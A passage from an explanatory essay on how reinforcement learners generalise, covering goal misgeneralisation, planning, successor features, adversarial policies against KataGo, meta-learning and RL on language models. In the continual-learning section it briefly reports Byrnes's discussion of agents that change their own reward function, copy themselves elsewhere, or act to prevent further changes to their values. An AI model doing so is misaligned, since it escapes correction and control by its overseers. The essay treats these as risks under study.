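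Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. Features of the first goal also kept their influence after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent placed much less weight on whatever was new in the second. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would tend to learn less about rings than one whose first goal had nothing in common with a red ring. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore significantly change the agent's final preferences.

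Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It represents the agent by a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. The predictions were accurate even for kinds of training sequence not used to fit the method. This is encouraging, but the mazes were small and the researchers already knew which features to consider.

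### Training on the cases that separate the rules

Random variation is an inefficient way to rule out an unintended goal if few cases distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of a mouse's training mazes, and returns range from 0 to 1. Always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce a mouse that follows that rule.

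Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose an objective based on *regret*, the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best possible return there. Training should minimise the regret in the worst level θ:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Bigl[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Bigr].$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner can have a regret close to 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such mazes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best score on this objective falls short by at most ε on any mixture of the levels. Under the usual objective, they prove only that a misgeneralising policy can score close to the best, not that training will find one.

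They tested the idea in three grid games, including mazes with cheese and a version of the game with keys and chests. To generalise correctly, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two games and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods replay levels where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score, and some also edit those levels to make similar ones. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were revealing. The best combination of methods did so in every game even at 0.001%, the lowest nonzero share tested.

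That combination used an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is rarely available outside simple games. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the program has obtained in the level. If the program has never opened many chests in a level where chests are scarce, this estimate is too low, and the level looks less useful for training than it is. In the game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training for this reason. The proof also assumes that the revealing levels are available and the reward is correct in them. When no training level separated the rules, the regret-based methods succeeded only if their edits could create one that did.

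### An environment the learner cannot identify

Ambiguity can remain even if the state contains all the information needed to choose correctly. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that marks their enclosure, or look through windows until it sees them, which works 95% of the time. It can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so reading earns more reward there. But in new zoos, it should look through the windows if it would misread more than 5% of the maps.

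From the robot's point of view, many possible zoos fit its training data D, and it doesn't know which one it is in. Its expected return in use is an average over these possible environments M:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\, J_M(\pi).$$

The environment stays the same throughout an episode, so the agent can use early events to infer which one it is in. The best policy generally needs memory for this, even when the best policy for each separate environment does not.

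Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing task. The program sees an image and names its label. A wrong guess earns −1 and the program has to guess again, while a correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. Suppose that for a new image, its training supports three labels with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it keeps repeating the most likely label, it never succeeds with probability 0.4. If it eliminates each wrong label, the average number of guesses is

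$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5.$$

With a limit of 20 guesses, repetition averages 8 wrong guesses and elimination averages 0.5. A program with no memory can't eliminate anything, but it can guess at random. It does best when it chooses each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that option, or about 47%, 33% and 19%. It then finds the answer in about 2.7 guesses on average.

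Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 images. When its first guess on a new image was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. A version that guessed randomly after its first mistake did better on new images, and so did one that ruled out the labels it had already tried. All three performed equally well on the training images.

Maximising training reward doesn't teach the program to hedge. Once it has learned the training images, its first guess is always right, so its reward doesn't depend on whether it would rule out a wrong label or repeat it. If the program has no memory, training discourages hedging. Such a program can't tell its second guess from its first, because the image hasn't changed, so it can only hedge by giving some probability to other labels. Guessing those labels would reduce its reward on training images.

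The CoinRun program also repeats a failed guess. *CoinRun* shows it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. In training, reaching that point had always ended the level. A program that remembered arriving there could treat the fact that the level hadn't ended as evidence against its rule and turn back.

Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each for departing from a combined policy, to encourage hedging. The combined policy kept an action available if any of the four favoured it. On new levels of four video games, this did better than PPO in three and equally well in the other. Simply adding randomness is less reliable, because a program should act decisively in a familiar maze and explore only when it is unsure. They acknowledge that a handful of policies is a crude substitute for all the environments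 that might fit the data.

### When a common rule is hard to find

Training in many similar environments may not resolve the ambiguity in practice, even if a single policy works well in all of them. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that finding this policy can take an impractical amount of experience.

They consider environments that share their states and actions, last *H* steps and have total rewards between 0 and 1. Generalisation is easy if the rewards differ very slightly. Over 100 steps, if the transitions are identical and the rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, the value of any policy changes by at most 0.01 between environments, so a policy that is good in one is good in all. But if the rewards differ by around 0.01 per step, the values can differ by as much as 1, the entire range.

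Malik and colleagues then add a condition they call *Weak Proximity*, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal in every environment from the usual starting state. Even so, in the worst case any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\min\bigl(|\mathcal{A}|^H,\; 2^d\bigr)$$

queries to find a good policy, where |𝒜| is the number of actions and *d* the number of features. With two actions, 30 steps and at least 30 features, this is about a billion. The result holds even if each environment is easy to solve separately and the learner can query a simulator at any state it likes.

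Solving the environments separately doesn't help. Suppose there are two environments, and going right earns 1 in both. After going left, the learner must go up to earn 1 in the first environment and down to earn 1 in the second. The best possible return after either first move is 1 in both environments, so their separate solutions don't favour going right. But a single policy that goes left can average at most 0.5 across the two. In a long task, there may be only one route that works in every environment and a billion that don't.

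*Strong Proximity* rules this out by requiring one policy to be nearly optimal from every state, including those it would normally avoid. If the environments also share the same deterministic transitions, a simple algorithm works with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the length of the task. At each step, it samples some environments, estimates the best return after each action in each of them, and takes the action with the highest average estimate.

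Malik and colleagues admit that these conditions are very restrictive. They suggest that a map from different-looking states to shared meanings could extend the result, for example by treating the traffic signs of different countries as equivalent. But their worst-case bound also applies to learning such a map.

### What a learner could do about ambiguity

A learner could try to detect ambiguity by training several policies and checking where they disagree, but they may all make the same mistake. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralisation across several training runs, and a group of CoinRun policies that all run to the right would not disagree. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different check for agents that set their own targets, in which an estimator rejects problematic targets. An estimator that checks only whether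 the agent can reach a target would still accept the end of a CoinRun level.

If the learner does recognise the ambiguity, it could ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024), whose methods let a learner detect unfamiliar situations and decide when to ask an expert for the right action. The expert's answer can provide information missing from the training levels, but the learner has to judge when it is worth asking for.

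The car that can't tell wet roads from dry ones could ask which kind it is on. If 10% of roads are wet, braking and steering at a speed of 40 both return 3.9 on average. With the answer, the car could steer on dry roads for a return of 5 and brake on wet ones for 3, which averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.9. If only 1% of roads are wet, it is worth up to 0.09. A car that has never considered wet roads would value the answer at 0 and never ask. With an obstacle ahead, there may also be no time to wait for a reply.

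Acting cautiously doesn't require an expert. Ghosh and colleagues describe two equally likely environments with three actions. One action always earns 0. Another earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and the third does the reverse. Each risky action averages −0.5, so a policy without memory should always take the safe action, even though it isn't the best choice in either environment.

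For a learner with memory, the same caution would be a mistake. It could try one risky action, see the reward and take the correct action from then on. With γ at 0.9, this has an expected return of −0.5 + 9 = 8.5, compared with 0 for staying safe. The calculation changes if the trial could end in a crash, since the learner would have no later steps in which to use what it learned. Caution also requires an action that is known to be safe. Offline learners' pessimism about untried actions wouldn't identify a safe action in CoinRun, where running to the right is the most familiar action.

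The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes keeping several interpretations open, which he calls *concept extrapolation*. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system rewarded for images of smiling people labelled "happy". When it meets a smiling face labelled "sad", it should detect that the expression and the text no longer match. It would then generate a separate candidate reward for each, instead of continuing with whichever one it learned. *CoinRun* applies a method of this kind to the game, and in one example the program goes back for the coin while the standard program stays stuck at the wall.

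One difficulty is the number of candidate rules. Armstrong describes images that contain two copies of the same digit, one above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of either digit is also enough to classify the image. The system needs more images, without labels, to learn which features can appear without each other. If those images don't show the relevant features separately, the system may consider the wrong rules.

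The program must also choose between the candidate rules it finds. In CoinRun, it can fetch the coin whenever it sees one and otherwise run to the right, which does well under both rules. The car in the motorway traffic jam can't compromise in this way, because one rule requires braking and the other steering. Armstrong suggests several ways to choose, including human feedback and a preference for simpler interpretations, but says that nobody yet knows which will work. He can construct examples in which the approach fails because there are too many options and a bad choice would do too much harm.

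## Predicting, planning and learning on the spot

The argument's first premise was that all the learner's evidence about value lies in its recorded experience of actions and rewards. Q-learning keeps only estimates of return from this experience. Most of what a robot observes has little to do with reward but can help predict what an action will do. A learner can use everything it observes to train a *model*, which predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. It can then *plan* by using the model to compare sequences of actions, including ones it has never tried.

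### A locked door

Suppose a robot explores a small maze before there is any reward in it. One door leads from the entrance E straight to room M, and a longer route to M goes through rooms X and Y. Another door leads from M to the goal room. Someone then puts a reward of 10 in the goal room. The robot finds it by going directly from E to M and then into the goal room, and it takes that route from then on. With γ at 0.9, its Q values are 10 for entering the goal room from M and 9 for going from E to M. The values along the longer route are still 0, because the robot explored it only before the reward was added.

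Now someone locks the door between E and M. The robot pushes it and stays at E. With a learning rate of 1, Q-learning lowers the value of pushing the door from 9 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the next push lowers it to 7.29. The value keeps shrinking but stays above 0, the robot's estimate for going to X, so the robot will push the locked door forever unless it sometimes acts at random.

A planner changes one entry in its model, so that the door now leads back to E, and recalculates the values from the goal backwards:

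| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| M to the goal room | 10 |
| Y to M | 9 |
| X to Y | 8.1 |
| E to X | 7.29 |
| Pushing the locked door | 6.56 |

The robot goes to X, although going that way has never earned it a reward.

This maze resembles the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments on rats. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) turned two kinds of Tolman's tasks into grid worlds. They describe the difference between the two types of learner as categorical rather than a matter of speed. A planner can choose correctly on its first attempt after the change, while a learner that stores only values must first travel the new route. Animals sometimes fail such tests and sometimes pass them on the first trial.

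The boundary between the two is less sharp in practice. A Q-learner with a replay buffer could retrain on its old records of the longer way and pass M's value back to E without taking another step. Sutton used this idea in Dyna, a 1990 design that learns a model while it acts and updates its values using the model's predictions. So the first premise is false if "experience of rewards" means only what followed each action in the past, but it still holds if experience includes every recorded transition, because the planner's new route uses only doors the robot has already gone through.

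The planner also has to find out that the door is locked for good. In the simulations by Russek and colleagues, the program is told about the barrier. Otherwise it has to infer it, and a common kind of model is slow to do so. As Hester and Stone (2011), in *Learning and Using Models*, explain, such a model counts how often each action led to each next state:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}.$$

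If the door opened 50 times before it failed once, the model gives it a 98% chance of opening on the next push. A robot that updates the counts and plans again after every push will switch to the longer way only after 118 failures.

A new shortcut can be harder to notice than a blocked path. If the robot's model contains a wall where there is now an opening, planning will never lead the robot to check. Sutton and Barto tested a remedy that gives the program a bonus reward for trying actions it hasn't tried for a long time. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a course handout, reproduces their results. In a maze where the path was blocked after 1,000 steps, the version with the bonus did better both before and after the change. In another maze, where a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, Sutton and Barto report that the version without the bonus never found it.

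### When the model has to guess

In a larger problem, the model also has to generalise. Hester and Stone treat learning a model as ordinary supervised learning, in which the state and action are the input and the next state and reward are the output. The model's predictions for new state-action pairs depend on which recorded pairs it treats as similar, so the second premise applies to predictions as well as values.

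Even so, a model can sometimes go further beyond its data than a value function can. Hester and Stone note that the *change* an action causes is often easier to generalise than the state it leads to. Suppose the car controller has found that braking reduces its speed by 5 at each step, at every recorded speed up to 40. From a speed of 40, the car travels 40 + 35 + … + 5 = 180 units before it stops. If the same rule holds at 120, it travels 1,500. With an obstacle 200 units ahead, the controller can work out that braking will be enough at 40 but not at 120, even though it has never driven at 120. The straight line through its two braking returns gave an answer that was not based on stopping distance.

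This is still extrapolation, and it would fail if the brakes overheated at high speed. It also covers only part of the decision. The controller's records don't show what steering does at 120 or, if it has never crashed, how large the penalty for a crash is.

Another weakness of planning is that it tends to favor routes that rely on the model's errors. Suppose a learned model of a large maze is right about 990 of its 1,000 walls but treats the other 10 as openings. A robot that wandered at random would rarely be affected. But a planner picks the shortest of many routes, and a route through a nonexistent opening is likely to look short, so its plans will run into those 10 walls far more often than chance would suggest.

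The same problem arises when an agent takes the highest of several uncertain value estimates, and acting corrects it in the same way. If the robot learns from each collision, 10 false openings need cause no more than 10 collisions. Small errors also build up over a long plan, as they do over a long trip for a driver that learned by imitation.

### New rewards in a familiar world

*Successor features* are a compromise between storing values and planning with a model. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the expected reward as a weighted sum of features of each transition:

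$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w.$$

The features φ describe what happens, and the weights *w* give the reward for each thing that happens. The learner then estimates how much of each feature it can expect in future, discounted in the usual way, and multiplies by the weights:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\phi_{t+i+1} \,\Big|\, s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Bigr], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

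The successor features ψ satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features replace the reward, so the learner can estimate ψ with the same methods it uses for values.

The can-collecting robot shows why the separation is useful. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time someone has to rescue it with a flat battery. Suppose that, under its present policy, searching now leads to an expected 12 cans and 2 rescues after discounting, while waiting leads to 5 cans and no rescues. Searching is worth 12 − 6 = 6 and waiting is worth 5, so the robot searches. If the penalty for a rescue rises to 10, searching is worth 12 − 20 = −8 and waiting is still worth 5. The robot can switch to waiting immediately, without experiencing any rescues under the new penalty.

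These numbers assume that the robot follows its old policy after the first action, and a new reward may call for a different policy. Barreto and colleagues therefore keep the successor features of several policies, each learned for an earlier task. In each state, the learner evaluates all of them with the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the resulting policy satisfies

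$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, it falls at most 2 below the best of the old policies. The bound doesn't guarantee that it comes close to the best possible policy for the new task, which may be unlike any of the old ones.

The features must also be able to express the new reward. If the office starts to penalise noise and no feature records noise, no choice of weights can represent the penalty. Even with the right features, the learner has to estimate the new weights from new rewards unless someone supplies them.

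Successor features don't cope with new dynamics. If the battery ages and runs flat twice as fast, the expected 2 rescues are wrong, and multiplying them by the correct penalty doesn't help. Tolman's tasks divide along the same line. In one, the animal explores a maze and then learns where the food is. In the other, a familiar path is blocked. Russek and colleagues compared what each method can do without further practice:

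| Change | Stored values | Successor representation | Model and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward appears in a known maze | Must relearn | Adapts | Adapts |
| A barrier blocks the usual path | Must relearn | Must relearn | Adapts |

Some versions of the successor representation recompute their predictions, either when making a choice or by replaying old experience. This reduces the problem with barriers, but it brings back some of the planning that successor features were meant to avoid. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) instead treats successor features from an old environment as noisy measurements of those in the new one. That should help when the two environments are similar, so the learner again depends on similarity.

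### Searching from an unfamiliar position

Go is a good test of whether planning can make up for poor value estimates because the program is given the exact rules, so its model has no errors for planning to exploit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the tests below began, has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. It learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits". No search can follow every line to the end of the game, so most lines stop at a position that the network must evaluate.

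*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against conventional wisdom, as evidence that reward-driven learning does more than reproduce known play. The move lacked human precedent, but AlphaGo had also practised against itself, so the move is weaker evidence of how the program handles positions unfamiliar to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested such positions directly. They trained an opponent, or *adversary*, specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It didn't become a strong player, and it still lost to human amateurs. It won by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but slowly:

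| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two results come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

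During most of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. This suggests why more search helped so little. Search can correct a bad estimate if it reaches a position where the mistake is obvious, but by the time the capture was close enough for the search to reach, it was often too late to prevent it.

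KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. After that, the original adversary almost never won, but it began to win again when Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later version of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

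| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice positions, 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice positions, 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
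| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

More search can therefore make up for some of a program's weaknesses. With eight times as much search, the program went from losing most of its games against one attacker to winning nearly all of them. Against other attackers, it still lost about half its games, even with far more search than that.

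The transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the program only faces opponents that play as it does and may never explore these positions enough. Most of the successful attacks were variations on one theme. The differences between them were subtle to people and didn't make the attacks harder for people to answer, but the network didn't generalise smoothly from one to the next. As with the filled line in Amidar, the network's measure of similarity separated positions that a person would group together.

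These win rates don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary games, because the adversary steered every game towards the program's weakest positions. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness in the years since KataGo's release. An unfamiliar position that arises by chance may be much less dangerous. But the tests show that an exact model and extensive planning don't guarantee good play when the planner relies on value estimates for positions outside its experience.

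### Learning within an episode

The Go programs also couldn't learn during a game. A program that lost its ring of stones in one game would make the same estimates in the next. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy to learn from recent experience. The policy has a memory and trains on many different tasks, so that it can use the first steps of a new task to decide how to act in the rest.

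In RL², a method that Duan, Schulman and colleagues published in 2016, the policy is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory that carries over from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the latest observation, its previous action and the resulting reward. Its memory lasts for several episodes of the same task and is reset when a new task begins. During training, ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's weights to maximise the total reward over those episodes. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. On new bandit problems and small random environments, RL² performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with performance guarantees for those problems. In a maze seen through a camera, it found the target faster on its second attempt by using information from the first.

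A small family of bandit tasks shows what such a policy learns. Each task has two levers and lasts ten pulls. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A policy without memory averages a total reward of 5 whatever it does. A policy with memory can try one lever and then choose correctly for the other nine pulls, which averages 9.5. Training provides no information about which lever is the good one in a new task, so the policy has to base its second pull on the result of the first, which didn't exist when training ended.

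DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale in its 2023 Adaptive Agent. The agent trained in a huge collection of simulated 3D worlds with different layouts, goals and hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. Its policy was a large transformer with a memory of earlier attempts, and an automatic curriculum chose tasks of suitable difficulty. In worlds held back from training, the agent tried out possible rules, used what it discovered and improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players.

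The worlds held back from training came from the same generator as the training worlds, so they were new combinations within a familiar range. This is interpolation between tasks in the sense that the settings stayed within the range covered in training. The agent still had to discover each world's rules for itself, using a way of finding them out that it had learned in training.

That way of learning can fail outside the family of tasks that produced it. Two rules earn the full 9.5 on the lever tasks. One is to stay with a lever after it pays and switch after it doesn't. The other is to use only the first pull to identify the good lever and then stick with it. If the paying lever instead alternates on every pull, the rule that sticks with one lever earns 5 out of 10 when its first pull pays and 4 when it doesn't, which is no better than guessing. The rule that switches after each failure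 earns at most 1, because from its first failure onward, the paying lever changes every time it switches. Training gave no reason to prefer either rule, so the method of learning is ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun program's goal.

Meta-reinforcement learning thus applies the third premise to how an agent finds the best action, rather than to which action is best. The best action in a new task can differ from that in every earlier task, as long as the agent can discover it in a similar way.

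### Turning novelty into experience

A learner can also keep changing its weights after training. In a 2025 essay, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted agents that would learn mainly from their own continuing experience. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) criticises their plan for controlling these agents. In the discussion below the post, though, Byrnes argues that goal misgeneralisation is usually a temporary problem for such agents.

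He argues that an agent that never stops learning can't spend most of its time in novel situations, because each one stops being novel once the agent has been in it. Suppose a plan looks good only because the agent has generalised badly. When the agent carries it out, the reward is disappointing, and the update lowers the plan's value. The agent then no longer generalises badly in that particular way. If the CoinRun program kept training after the coin moved, it would reach the end wall, receive no reward, and gradually lose its preference for going there.

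The argument requires rewards to keep arriving after training, which is a demanding condition. A game can supply its own score, but someone would have to measure how well a delivery robot or a car has done. A single experience may also not be enough to learn from, as it wasn't for the robot that pushed a locked door 118 times. Because neural networks can lose old skills as they learn new ones, an update that improves behavior in one situation may worsen it in another.

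Byrnes himself makes two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, so the correction comes too late. His examples are an agent that changes its own reward function and one that copies itself elsewhere, but a car crash is also irreversible. Suppose a car faces 100 unrelated novel situations, with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each. Even if it learns perfectly from every one it survives, it has a 37% chance of surviving them all.

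The other exception is a state that the learner deliberately avoids. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In his account, the brain's reward function would assign the drug a high reward, but the learned value function assigns it a low value and determines the choice, so the person never has the experience that would change that value. Most people would be glad of this result, but a learner can avoid a good action in the same way, and continual learning will not correct an estimate that the learner never tests.

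A commenter on the post objected that these exceptions may cover the cases that matter most. A sufficiently capable agent might act to prevent further changes to its values, which Byrnes agrees would be an important irreversible action. He also accepts the commenter's point that agents may take on problems so hard that people can't judge whether the results are good, in which case the reward can't correct mistakes that nobody recognises. The commenter still objected that the reward may never distinguish between some goals. For example, everyday rewards might fit both valuing all minds that can feel and valuing only living human beings. Byrnes replied that human social instincts probably do respond to the thought of a suffering computer program, and that his post was about more blatant failures.

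The nine rounds of training in Go offer some evidence on how quickly experience makes novel situations rarer. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest attacker, usually in more than 95% of games when it had a moderate amount of search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. But each new attacker found a variation that the defender handled badly, and learning from one variation gave too little protection against the next. The researchers suggest defences that update the program while an opponent is still learning to exploit it, though they didn't test any. A car on ordinary roads doesn't face an opponent searching for its weaknesses, so a car that keeps learning may have an easier task than KataGo did. It would still have to make its first choice in each new situation before it could learn anything from that situation.

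## Language models trained by reinforcement

Most of the learners described so far started with random weights. A language model starts reinforcement learning after *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. It therefore has a rich measure of similarity before it receives any reward, and researchers disagree about how much reinforcement adds to what the model learned in pretraining.

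### Tokens as actions

The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far in reply. The action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text to form the next state. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a program that checks the finished reply and gives 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a *verifiable reward*.

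Without discounting, the value of a state is the probability that the model will finish correctly. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that a token's advantage is then the change it makes to that probability. If the chance of success rises from 20% to 50% when the model starts to work backwards from the answer, that step has an advantage of 0.3, even though no reward arrives until the end.

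One can also treat the whole reply as a single action, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit. GRPO, a widely used method, does this. It draws a group of replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

If 2 replies out of 8 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, and every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in a group of 8, so reinforcement depends heavily on solutions the model already produces occasionally.

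Pretraining also affects how much an update on one problem changes the network's behavior on others, because it shapes the network's gradients. For example, a pretrained network may process a word problem about zoo animals and one about school teachers mainly through the arithmetic they share, so that practice on one helps with the other. A network with random weights has not yet learned to detect that shared arithmetic.

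### More likely, or new?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have found new solutions, or it may just produce more often the ones it already had. To separate these, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

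Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both at least once, so its pass@128 is 99.9%, while the trained model's is only 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions that others had trained by reinforcement on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues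 also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that reinforcement makes good reasoning more frequent but adds no new reasoning patterns. *Distillation*, in which a model learns to copy the reasoning of a stronger one, did add new patterns.

A model given many attempts also has more chances to guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. The trained model's figure was 23 out of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, since a program has to pass every test.

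Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer in *ProRL* and concluded the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) note in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that ProRL's gains came on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models are weak.

Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so in the strictest sense reinforcement adds nothing new. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but their claim is about realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024. Still, a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use without a reliable way to recognise it, and raising its frequency to one in two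 may matter more in practice than whether it counts as new.

The narrowing may also come from the objective and not from reinforcement learning as such. Standard training maximises the average success rate on a single attempt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average *logarithm* of the success rate instead. On that scale, raising one problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 50% to 100%, whereas the ordinary average gives the second change 50 times the weight. The logarithm also has a direct connection to pass@k:

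$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary training follows only the first term. The new method approximates the sum by averaging the updates over only the successful attempts, so failures don't dilute the effect of a rare success. Its inventors trained two models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In 7 of the 8 comparisons, pass@k was higher than for both the base model and a version trained with GRPO. This shows that training doesn't inevitably lose the rarer solutions, though it doesn't prove that the solutions were new in Yue and colleagues' sense.

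### Controlling what the model has seen

Sutton's complaint that nobody knows what language models were trained on applies to both sides of this dispute. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by creating all the training data themselves. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which others, so they could set the exact number of operations in each problem. They pretrained a small model (100 million weights) only on problems of 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, to rule out lucky guesses.

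They then applied GRPO with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Problems in the test | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations (familiar) | pass@128 close to its maximum | pass@1 rose, but pass@128 did not, whichever range the model practised on |
| 11–14 operations (the edge) | Some success in 128 attempts | pass@128 rose after practice on 11–14 |
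| 15–20 operations (far beyond) | Almost no success in 128 attempts | pass@128 rose after practice on 11–14 |

The top row matches the findings of Yue and colleagues, and the other two match those of *ProRL*. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier studies disagreed because they tested problems from different rows. Standard mathematics and coding problems are well covered in pretraining, while the synthetic tasks on which others reported large gains are not. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the practice problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, and the gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or too hard.

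The bottom row is extrapolation in the sense of going beyond a range of settings, because a model that had never seen a problem with more than 14 operations improved on problems with up to 20. Each operation was familiar, but the model had to chain more of them together without an error.

A second experiment tested how strongly reinforcement depends on the similarities that pretraining establishes. The problems now came in two kinds of story with the same arithmetic. Pretraining covered the first kind in full, up to 20 operations, but included only the simplest problems, with 2 operations, from the second, if any. Half of the reinforcement problems came from the second kind. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement failed to teach the model to solve such problems. At 1%, reinforcement worked even for problems with 20 operations.

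The model failed even though it practised on the second kind of story throughout. It presumably solved so few of those problems that there was almost nothing to reinforce. With 1%, it had enough initial ability for its skill with the first kind to carry over. On problems of up to 10 operations, its correct solutions mostly repeated structures from the first kind of story, but on longer problems they more often used different ones.

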